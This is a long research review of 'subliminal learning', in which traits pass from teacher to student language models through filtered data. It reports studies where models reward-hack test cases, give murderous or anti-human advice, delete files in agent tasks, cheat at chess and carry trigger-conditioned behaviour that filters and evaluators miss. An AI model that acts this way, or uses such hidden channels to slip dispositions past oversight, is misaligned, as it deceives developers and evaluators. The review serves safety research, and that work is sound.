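In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one with a wrong expected answer. A program could pass every test only by treating that case as an exception, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, the model hacked 28 per cent of the time.

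The researchers generated ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones and used an automated judge to remove any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked many of the responses by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples, all with honest programs. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged hacking, then tested it on new problems of the same kind.

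The model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers trained it on the same kind of honest examples but kept the original prompt, it hacked less often. So the answers alone can't explain the increase, which depended on training the model to produce, without being asked, reasoning it had first written under pressure to hack.

That reasoning was often suspect. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent included a remark that one was wrong. In one trace, the model had to write a program to find the smallest of three numbers. It noted that the expected answer was wrong, considered a workaround to satisfy the test, and then wrote the correct program. A filter that checks only the program would keep this example, and the student would learn to consider the workaround.

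Azarbal and colleagues also report that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack only when asked.

The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples to test whether the effect depended on a hidden signal that only the same base model could pick up. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more if the researchers had removed the prompt than if they had kept it, so the visible reasoning probably carried at least part of the disposition. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where a hidden signal may have added to it.

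The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the traces teach a model to think about hacking, while the answers teach it to decide against it. The answers would matter more for a model that already hacks often. The researchers haven't yet trained a student on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the traces contribute. They have found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

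In later work, Azarbal and colleagues used the change of prompt to prevent misbehaviour. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on those responses paired with a more tolerant prompt. As in deliberative alignment, the aim is for the model to keep behaving well when the instruction is removed.

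## Can a trait pass through traces that never mention it?

A careful reader could have found clues in some of the traces described so far. GPT-4o-mini's traces openly mentioned passing the tests, and some of the words that distinguished Tang and Yen's teachers also appeared in the sentences that had shaped the teachers' values. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove every such clue. They gave one copy of a base model a trait, through either a system prompt or fine-tuning, and had this teacher answer prompts unrelated to the trait. They discarded any answer that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rest, and asked this student questions that would reveal the trait.

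The researchers mainly trained students on lists of numbers written by a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favourite animal or tree. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. Number lists from a misaligned teacher, one that gives malicious or harmful answers, also made students misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

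### Misalignment through school mathematics

Cloud and colleagues then used reasoning traces as the carrier. Their teacher model was fine-tuned to write code with security holes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe how a model trained only to write such code may endorse extremist politics or rule by AI in conversations unrelated to programming.

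The teacher solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems like the one about the baker, and wrote out its reasoning. Two filters kept a trace only if its final answer was correct and an automated rater gave it at least 78 out of 100 for alignment. A solution that suggested cheating the shelters would have failed the alignment filter even if the arithmetic was right.

The student trained on the surviving traces gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Students trained on traces from aligned teachers did not, so training on mathematics can't by itself explain the change. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes a student's advice to a user who had had enough of their husband. When the researchers asked a student what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

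Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment mathematics can carry. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to respond badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used these as teachers. They counted an answer as misaligned if an automated rater scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. These are the averages over four teachers:

| Model | Misaligned answers (%) |
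|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7 |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3 |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to general prompts | 57.6 |
| Student trained on the teacher's mathematics solutions | 25.6 |
| Student whose own mathematics solutions the teacher scored | 24.5 |

Training on mathematics passed on much less misalignment than training on general prompts, although the students saw over six times as many mathematics examples. This may be because a teacher has few chances to show bad judgement while solving an equation, even in ways subtle enough to pass a filter.

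The comparison doesn't include a student that learned mathematics from an aligned teacher, so erosion could account for part of the rise from 6.7 to 25.6 per cent. Erosion probably isn't the main cause, because when Askin and colleagues reversed the experiment, aligned teachers made misaligned students safer with every kind of data the researchers tried.

In another version, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The student's answers were misaligned 28.0 per cent of the time when the training text was the teacher's own mathematics solutions, and 21.8 per cent when it was the reference solutions that come with the problems. The teacher hadn't written the reference solutions, so whatever the student picked up from it in that case must have come through the probabilities.

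### Is there a hidden message in the text?

Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to detect the traits, but this didn't work reliably. They then tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. If the examples contained a message, reading them might have been enough to pick it up. This test also failed to reveal the traits reliably. Cloud says in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at recognising the ones associated with a trait.

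Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggests in the same article that the filters may have missed something meaningful. Failed searches can't rule this out, since a better reader might find what they missed. Changing the student's base model is a stronger test, because any model should be able to learn from meaningful content in the text.

Most of these transfers failed. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student, and transfer between different GPT models was also unreliable. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting weights. The version of the study published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base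 models.

A transfer could also fail because the second model is bad at learning the trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) checked this using a skill instead of a disposition. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, leaving out anything about letters or spelling. A student with the same base model learned from these answers and improved at counting letters from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a control student that learned from the original model's answers scored 26.6. A student based on a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, because it reached 80.9 per cent when it trained on letter counting directly.

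The same limit seems to apply when the student never reads the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes students that picked up a trait from a judge model's scores on their own answers. The trait did not detectably transfer when the judge and student had different base models.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a way around the limit. Gemma 3 12B was told to fill its answers to open-ended questions with love for something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and other models trained on those answers picked up the sentiment. But the instructions put the sentiment into the meaning of the text, so it isn't surprising that other models could learn it.

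Tang and Yen's result is harder to reconcile with the limit. Their Qwen teachers' attitudes to harm passed through science traces to Ministral and Granite, whose base models differ from the teachers'. Perhaps words such as "hold" and "alone" carried a faint meaning that any model could pick up. This matters for developers who use other companies' models as teachers, as Olmo's developers did. A signal that only works within one base model should have little effect on their students, but a faint meaning could still influence them.

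### Eight new carriers

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a favourite animal through a system prompt and tested eight new carriers for this kind of trait. Five were lists of words: colours, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals. The other three were news summaries, reasoning traces for GSM8K problems, and reasoning traces for common-sense questions. Each student trained on up to 10,000 examples and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. They repeated this for nine animals.

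Every carrier transferred the preference for at least some of the animals. Lists of names worked well for all nine. With news summaries, students of the teacher that preferred whales chose whales almost every time, but the preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. Egan and colleagues don't explain these differences.

Common-sense traces carried the preferences more strongly on average than mathematics traces. A common-sense question allows more variation in the teacher's wording, which leaves more room both for a hidden signal and for meaning that a filter might miss. The filters kept a trace only if it reached the right answer, it did not contain the animal's name, and GPT-4.1 judged it almost certain that the trace did not refer to the animal.

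The last check was needed for the lists of names. Lionel made up almost 8 per cent of the names in the lion-loving teacher's lists, and Leo made up 6 per cent. GPT-4.1 rejected more than three quarters of that teacher's name lists, compared with about 1 per cent of its number lists. Some weaker associations may have passed the check, which would support Hickok's suspicion. But GPT-4.1 rejected less than a fifth of the giraffe-loving teacher's name lists, and that preference also transferred strongly.

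The students trained on reasoning traces showed little preference when the researchers asked ordinary questions. They showed a stronger preference when the researchers also told them to reason first, in the format of their training traces. So a developer who asked only "What is your favourite animal?" could wrongly conclude that no preference had passed to the student. Cloud and colleagues found something similar with students trained on number lists, where putting a few numbers before the question helped reveal the preference.

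### Which preferences move together?

A student may also acquire a preference that is close to its teacher's but not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for this with 30 colours. They trained one student for each colour a teacher could favour, then measured how likely each student was to name each of the 30. The results form a trait-transfer matrix, with a row for each teacher's colour and a column for each possible answer. The cell for teacher colour z and answer z′ is

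SL(z, z′) = average over ten questions q of log [p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q)]

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the student answers z′ before and after training, so a cell of zero means no change. Suppose training raises the probability that a student of an emerald-loving teacher answers "green" from 2 to 10 per cent. The cell for emerald and green is then log 5, or about 1.6.

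Zhao and Zhong made similar matrices for 30 animals and 30 cities, and sorted each set into six groups, such as shades of red or cities in one region. Some answers become more or less likely whatever the teacher prefers, so they subtracted the average effect of each teacher and each answer. In all 30 combinations of model, trait, carrier and training method they tested, an answer gained more on average when it was in the same group as the teacher's preferred answer. The difference ranged from 0.03 to 5.8, so some clusters were barely visible and others were very strong.

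The broad pattern was similar across models. When the carrier was number lists, the median correlation between two models' group patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. The pattern was also similar whether the carrier was numbers or random tokens, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.96. Animals also clustered when the carrier was GSM8K solutions, so the clustering isn't limited to meaningless lists.

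The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in about a quarter of the 900 cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. In the other 678 cases, a different answer gained more. In one extreme example, the teacher loved vermilion. Compared with a control student, its student's log-probability of answering "red" rose by 10.9, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16, so a test for "vermilion" alone would have detected almost no change.

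Misalignment can spread in a similar way. Askin and colleagues trained a teacher to be misaligned when tutoring people in medicine. They then trained a student to match this teacher's probabilities on text written by another model, which was misaligned when summarising sports stories. The student gave misaligned answers to 62 per cent of medical tutoring prompts and 76 per cent of requests for medical advice, but only 27 per cent of requests for sports summaries. Its misalignment resembled the teacher's more closely than that of the model that wrote the text, and was most common in medical advice, an area close to the teacher's training.

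### Deleting files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an unsafe habit can pass between agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). They trained a teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

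The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In each, it could delete something or choose a safer action. There were also two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

| Model | Destructive choice in a one-step test (%) | Destructive first choice in a multi-step test (%) | Multi-step tests in which something was destroyed (%) |
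|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the one-step test, even the control students became more destructive. The plans they were trained on were short and usually named a single action, so they had learned to commit to one immediately. In the multi-step test, where students could investigate before acting, the control students chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model, but the deletion teacher's student still did so in a quarter of cases. The effect also varied a lot by chance, with three training runs giving 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent in the one-step test.

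The student can't have learned this by copying the actions in the plans. The deletion teacher's plans that passed the filter used milder tools than the reversible-action teacher's plans did, so copying them would have made the student more cautious. But the filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the deletion teacher's plans, and the mix of tasks that remained might reflect what the teacher preferred to do in the tasks that were removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the larger teachers' plans, and those teachers' students still became more destructive.

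A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive in the one-step test, from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent. This is weak evidence of transfer between base models, because the random-task teacher's student had a larger increase even though its teacher had no deletion bias to pass on. The plans used to transmit the trait in all these tests were also very different from reasoning traces, since they were typically only about a dozen words long.

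### From favourite animals to values

A favourite animal is a convenient trait to test because it is easy to count and has no obvious connection with numbers or sums. A rise from 12 to 60 per cent is therefore strong evidence that something has passed from teacher to student, though it is less clear what. A reader who commented on Cloud and colleagues' post repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano and found that the student also named the owl more often as its least favourite animal. The rate was only 1.05 per cent, but the original model's was below 0.0005 per cent. Training may have made the word "owl" more likely in general, without giving the model anything like a fondness for owls.

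We would learn little about values from even a consistent preference for owls, because a value affects what a model does when it has to give something up or when nobody asks about it directly. Cloud and colleagues report that they couldn't pass on a tendency to seek wealth, and according to Nature Asia, they describe the traits in their study as simplistic.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a tendency closer to a value. They used a steering vector to make a Qwen3.6 model cheat at chess in an environment where it could beat the computer opponent only by hacking the game. They then trained students to match this teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers. The students tried to hack 58.3 per cent of their games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of teachers steered in random directions, or not steered at all, tried to hack at most 7.3 per cent.

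Some worrying dispositions appear only under certain conditions. For example, a model that was secretly loyal to someone might behave normally until it had a chance to help them. As a harmless stand-in, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number lists answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained such a name, and never otherwise. A student that learned only from the numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French. Dang and colleagues tried to pass on a habit of deleting things only after a trigger phrase and failed completely, though their teacher had learned the habit less well.

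Dang and colleagues also tested the students with prompts that forbade destructive actions. In nearly every set-up, the students took such actions in no more than 3 per cent of cases. They had become more likely to delete things when the instructions left the choice open, but they mostly obeyed a clear prohibition.

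## Why do hidden traits transfer, and when do they fail to?

Training a student model on number lists that never mention owls can make it prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. According to the theorem, when the student imitates the teacher, one small training step can't move it further from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the input.

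### One small step towards the teacher

Let D be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input the student trains on, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by JD.

Suppose the student minimises half the squared difference between the outputs. The gradient of this loss is −J′JD, where J′ is the transpose of J, so a training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJ′JD. The inner product of this change with D tells us whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

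D · ηJ′JD = η(JD) · (JD) = η|JD|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If D came from a gradient step on examples of the trait, the student's loss on those examples also falls, even though the student was never trained on them. The cross-entropy loss puts another matrix between J′ and J, but the result still can't be negative.

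An invented model has two weights, both starting at 0, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its output on the input (1, 0) measures its preference for owls. Training on that input raises the teacher's w₁ to 0.1, so D = (0.1, 0). In a model this simple, J is just the input.

The student now trains on the teacher's output for a different input, (1, 1). The teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.01, 0.01), so its preference for owls rises from 0 to 0.01. If the student repeats this step until it matches the teacher on this input, both weights reach 0.05. It then has half of the teacher's preference for owls, and a change in w₂ that the teacher never had.

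The teacher and student both output 0 on the input (0, 1), so JD is zero and the student learns nothing. An input can transfer the trait only if the teacher's change in weights affects the teacher's output on that input.

The example also shows why the starting weights matter. If the student starts from (0, 0.5), it outputs 0.5 on the input (1, 1), while the teacher outputs 0.1. Training then lowers both of the student's weights by 0.04, mostly because the two models started from different weights. As a result, the student's preference for owls falls, even though the teacher's is stronger.

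### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network with ten outputs for the digits and a few meaningless auxiliary outputs, all computed from shared layers. The teacher learns to classify labelled images of digits, which changes its auxiliary outputs only by changing the shared layers.

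The student started from the same weights as the teacher did and learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, but it classified more than half of the real digits correctly, compared with about one in ten by chance.

The theorem covers only one small training step, but this student took many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the direction of each step in the same kind of experiment. Throughout training, the steps towards matching the auxiliary outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit classification, and this alignment helped cause the student's improvement. This result comes from one small network and may not hold for a language model.

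Experiments on language models depart from the theorem's assumptions in two other ways. First, the student usually trains on the tokens the teacher wrote, not on the teacher's probabilities for each token. On average, these tokens push the student in the same direction as the probabilities would, but a single token may push it the other way, so a weak signal needs many examples. Second, in many experiments the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, which doesn't change its weights, so there is no D for the student to move towards.

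### A steering vector in the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, fill this last gap by treating the system prompt as a steering vector. They recorded Qwen2.5-7B's activations with and without an instruction to love cats, and took the average difference as the teacher's vector. The student's vector was the difference between its activations before and after training. The two vectors became more similar during training. When a student learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

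They then tested whether the vectors cause the transfer. When they removed the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher wrote its number lists, the lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector in place of the prompt, the lists passed on the preference. The teacher's vector therefore accounts for nearly all of the prompt's effect on the lists. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the preference, so that vector doesn't account for everything the student learned from the lists.

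A student can learn a cat vector from numbers because the vector has two effects. It makes a model talk about cats, and it slightly changes which numbers that particular model writes. A filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the change in the numbers. The student can reproduce that change by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats. Blank and colleagues found that students learn even a random vector from a steered teacher's numbers, but the students acquire no recognisable trait because a random vector has no meaning.

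This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the more a preference's vector changed Qwen's favourite animal, the better that preference tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on Qwen's answers, and those preferences didn't transfer. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a simpler measure, the strength of the teacher's own preference, predicted transfer about as well in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Once they controlled for that strength, they could no longer detect a link between the vector's effect and transfer.

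In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how the change builds up. For each number list, they calculated a preference gap, which is the list's log-probability under the biased prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. A list with a probability of 0.003 under the owl prompt and 0.002 under neutral prompts has a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. A single list's gap can be negative, but the average gap over everything the biased teacher writes can't be, because it is a KL divergence.

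A list's gap only weakly predicted how far one training step on that list moved the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap predicted its student's total movement much better, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. This suggests that many weak effects add up, though averaging over a group would raise the correlation anyway by removing the noise in individual lists.

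The students' behaviour is a more direct test. Qwen students trained on lists with larger gaps acquired a stronger owl preference, but among Llama students only the group with the largest gaps differed clearly from the rest. Limiting the student's movement in the trait direction also reduced the transfer, which is evidence that this movement is part of the cause.

### Which numbers carry the signal?

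Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) traces the signal to pairs of "entangled" tokens. A model computes all its token probabilities from a smaller set of internal values, as *Was It Owl a Dream* explains, so it can't adjust each one independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that favours owls might therefore write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl". In line with this, the researchers found that putting "087" in the prompt could be enough to make a model favour owls.

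Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled with the trait, and the trait still transferred. Blank and colleagues also point out that a student that loves cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which it might do if training had only made the word "cat" more likely. The evidence on this is mixed, since the reader who repeated Cloud and colleagues' experiment saw a small rise in "owl" as the least favourite animal.

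Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasise divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, after "482, 97" an owl-loving teacher might predict a 3 and a cat-loving one a 6. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss.

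By contrast, when Tang and Yen left out the positions in their science traces where their two teachers disagreed, much of the gap in harm avoidance remained. So the few tokens that seem to explain transfer through number lists explain only part of the transfer through reasoning traces, where the teacher's wording can also carry some meaning.

The order of the numbers in the teacher's lists may matter too. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling them sharply reduced the transfer, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same in other chat models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it writes the lists. On this account, the teacher's biases affect the numbers in a complicated way that only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover, and small changes to the lists destroy the signal.

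But transfer doesn't always depend on the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began a list with each number, then filled new lists with random draws that matched those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, and 5 to 36 per cent in four larger OLMo models. In some models, then, much of the hidden signal is just a change in how often each number appears.

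### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues question whether the effect would occur in ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists using LoRA at different ranks. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the added weights can change each of the model's weight matrices. The table gives the percentage of responses that named the target animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
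|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The preference transferred best at an intermediate LoRA rank that varied by animal, and it did not transfer under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. They suggest that a student could learn only which numbers the teacher tends to write, but that at some ranks it learns a different solution that is entangled with the teacher's preference.

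Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models, but they see this as part of the mechanism. Fully fine-tuned students learned the teacher's vector less strongly and less consistently, perhaps too weakly to change their answers. One of Nief and colleagues' own results fits this view. Below rank 64, the most important direction in the added weights alone reproduced most of the effect, as we would expect if the student had learned something like one steering vector.

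Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, showed that the pattern also depends on the learning rate and the amount of data. Earlier comparisons had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng tuned it separately for each rank, the preference transferred well at low ranks. With high ranks and full fine-tuning, it failed to transfer from 10,000 examples, whatever the learning rate, but transferred with more data. Full fine-tuning needed the most data, and approached LoRA's results only as the dataset grew towards a million examples.

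The extra examples had to differ from one another. At high ranks, training on the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training on 25,800 examples twice. Feng also noticed that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for each of about 30,000 requests to the teacher, which made the lists less varied. The first number in each list was about as unpredictable as a choice among 100 equally likely numbers, compared with nearly 800 in freshly generated data.

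Tang and colleagues transferred preferences to Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning, which is further evidence that transfer doesn't require LoRA. They used plain gradient descent, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Blank and colleagues had found that transfer needs an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, because otherwise a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work with a much higher learning rate.

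Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is therefore too strong, although LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data it needs. A developer who fully fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples may not see it. But Olmo 3's developers used about 2.25 million examples, so the effect could still matter in practice even if it requires hundreds of thousands. The threshold for reasoning traces may differ from the one for number lists, because each trace contains far more tokens, many of them unrelated to the trait.

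Feng's experiments also show how a test can miss a preference. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability that the student would answer "cat" rose steadily from the start, but for about a thousand steps the student almost never gave that answer. The test excluded the least likely tokens when sampling answers, so "cat" couldn't appear until its probability passed a threshold.

### The prompt has to match

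Nief and colleagues found that a preference can also depend on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A student trained with this prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same prompt, 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, and 19.9 per cent with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt and 0.9 per cent of the time with Qwen's.

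The researchers turned the LoRA weights on and off at individual tokens to find out where the preference was stored. The student showed most of the preference when the weights were active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little when they were active at every other token instead. The student seems to have attached the preference to a word that appeared in every training example.

The wording of the prompt matters more than its position. Students trained on lists from a teacher that preferred owls named the owl in at most 21.4 per cent of their answers with the usual system prompt. When the researchers instead put the same words at the start of the user's message during testing, the figure rose to as much as 57.9 per cent. Students could also learn a preference with an empty system prompt, but the preference then depended on the markers that separate the user's turn from the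 model's, which are the same in every conversation.

This explains why a trait can seem fragile in the laboratory and still matter in a released model. If a developer uses the same prompt or markers in training and in the released model, the conditions match and the trait can appear, but an evaluator who uses a different prompt may not find it. Similarly, Egan and colleagues found that their student models' favourite animals emerged more clearly in the format of the training traces.

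### Weak correlations that add up

In all these experiments, a biased teacher writes the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism that works even with text from other sources. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r, they assume that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here the vector φ(s) represents the system prompt, and the vector ψ(p, r) represents the user's prompt and the response together. Each has about 10,000 components. Measurements of real models support the approximation, which becomes more accurate as the number of components increases.

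Telling a model to love owls then corresponds to the direction v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt). The instruction raises the log-probability of a response by about v · ψ(p, r), which is essentially the preference gap that Liu, Dong and colleagues measured.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title as the paper, explain how this could change a student. They assume that fine-tuning leaves ψ almost unchanged and mainly moves φ(no prompt), the model's default state, towards the sum of the training examples' ψ vectors. If that sum points even partly along v, the student starts to behave as if someone had told it to love owls.

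A trait can transfer even if nobody could pick out a biased example by reading it. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the student towards owls by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction. The average pushes add up to 500, while the random variation mostly cancels and leaves a total of only about 100.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this by selecting examples from an existing dataset of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. For each example, they measured how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, strengthened a model's preference for the better response. They removed examples directly related to the behaviour, kept those with the largest increases, and trained a student on them without the system prompt. The student answered in Spanish even though none of its training examples were in Spanish. The same method could produce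 a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

Feng repeated this kind of selection for owls, training an OLMo student with DPO on the top 5 per cent of the pairs. Transfer grew with LoRA rank, the opposite of the trend with number lists, so hidden transfer isn't always stronger at low ranks. Feng has no explanation for the reversal.

Both this account and the steering-vector account call for some caution. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns that researchers may favour linear explanations because linear effects are the easiest to find. It also gives an example of irregular transfer from Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through number lists but not through code.

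### Why some carriers cross between base models

Under the log-linear account, a trait can pass between different base models if they have similar vectors ψ. Such similarity is plausible for natural language, because models learn from much of the same text and so may form similar associations between wording and attitudes. A link between owls and "087" has no such common source and may result from accidents of training. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that their selected examples worked across model families, and shared associations could also explain how Tang and Yen's science traces affected Ministral and Granite.

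But natural language doesn't always help. Blank and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards a trait made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. Steering usually helped when the teacher was the same model. When they steered OLMo and tested it on Qwen's text, it got worse at predicting the number lists and no better at predicting the natural language.

Number lists can sometimes carry a trait between different models as well. Tang and colleagues trained many students with different settings and compared each with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They counted transfer as successful when a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

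| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
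| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

All ten success rates were well above chance. The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for transfer, not that it is necessary, so these results don't contradict it. Most of the gains between different models were small, though, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The models also split text into tokens in the same or similar ways, which many pairs of models don't.

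A model can pass on a preference to other models yet be poor at learning one. Tang and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its original training. One version, saved a little over halfway through, passed on a preference to later versions but was a poor student. Swapping which of two models was the teacher and which was the student could also greatly change how much transferred. A failed transfer from one model to another therefore doesn't show that the teacher's data are harmless to a third model.

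Hidden traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation. In these experiments, students continued passages of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The researchers had removed passages that mentioned bears, but the students still learned from the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position.

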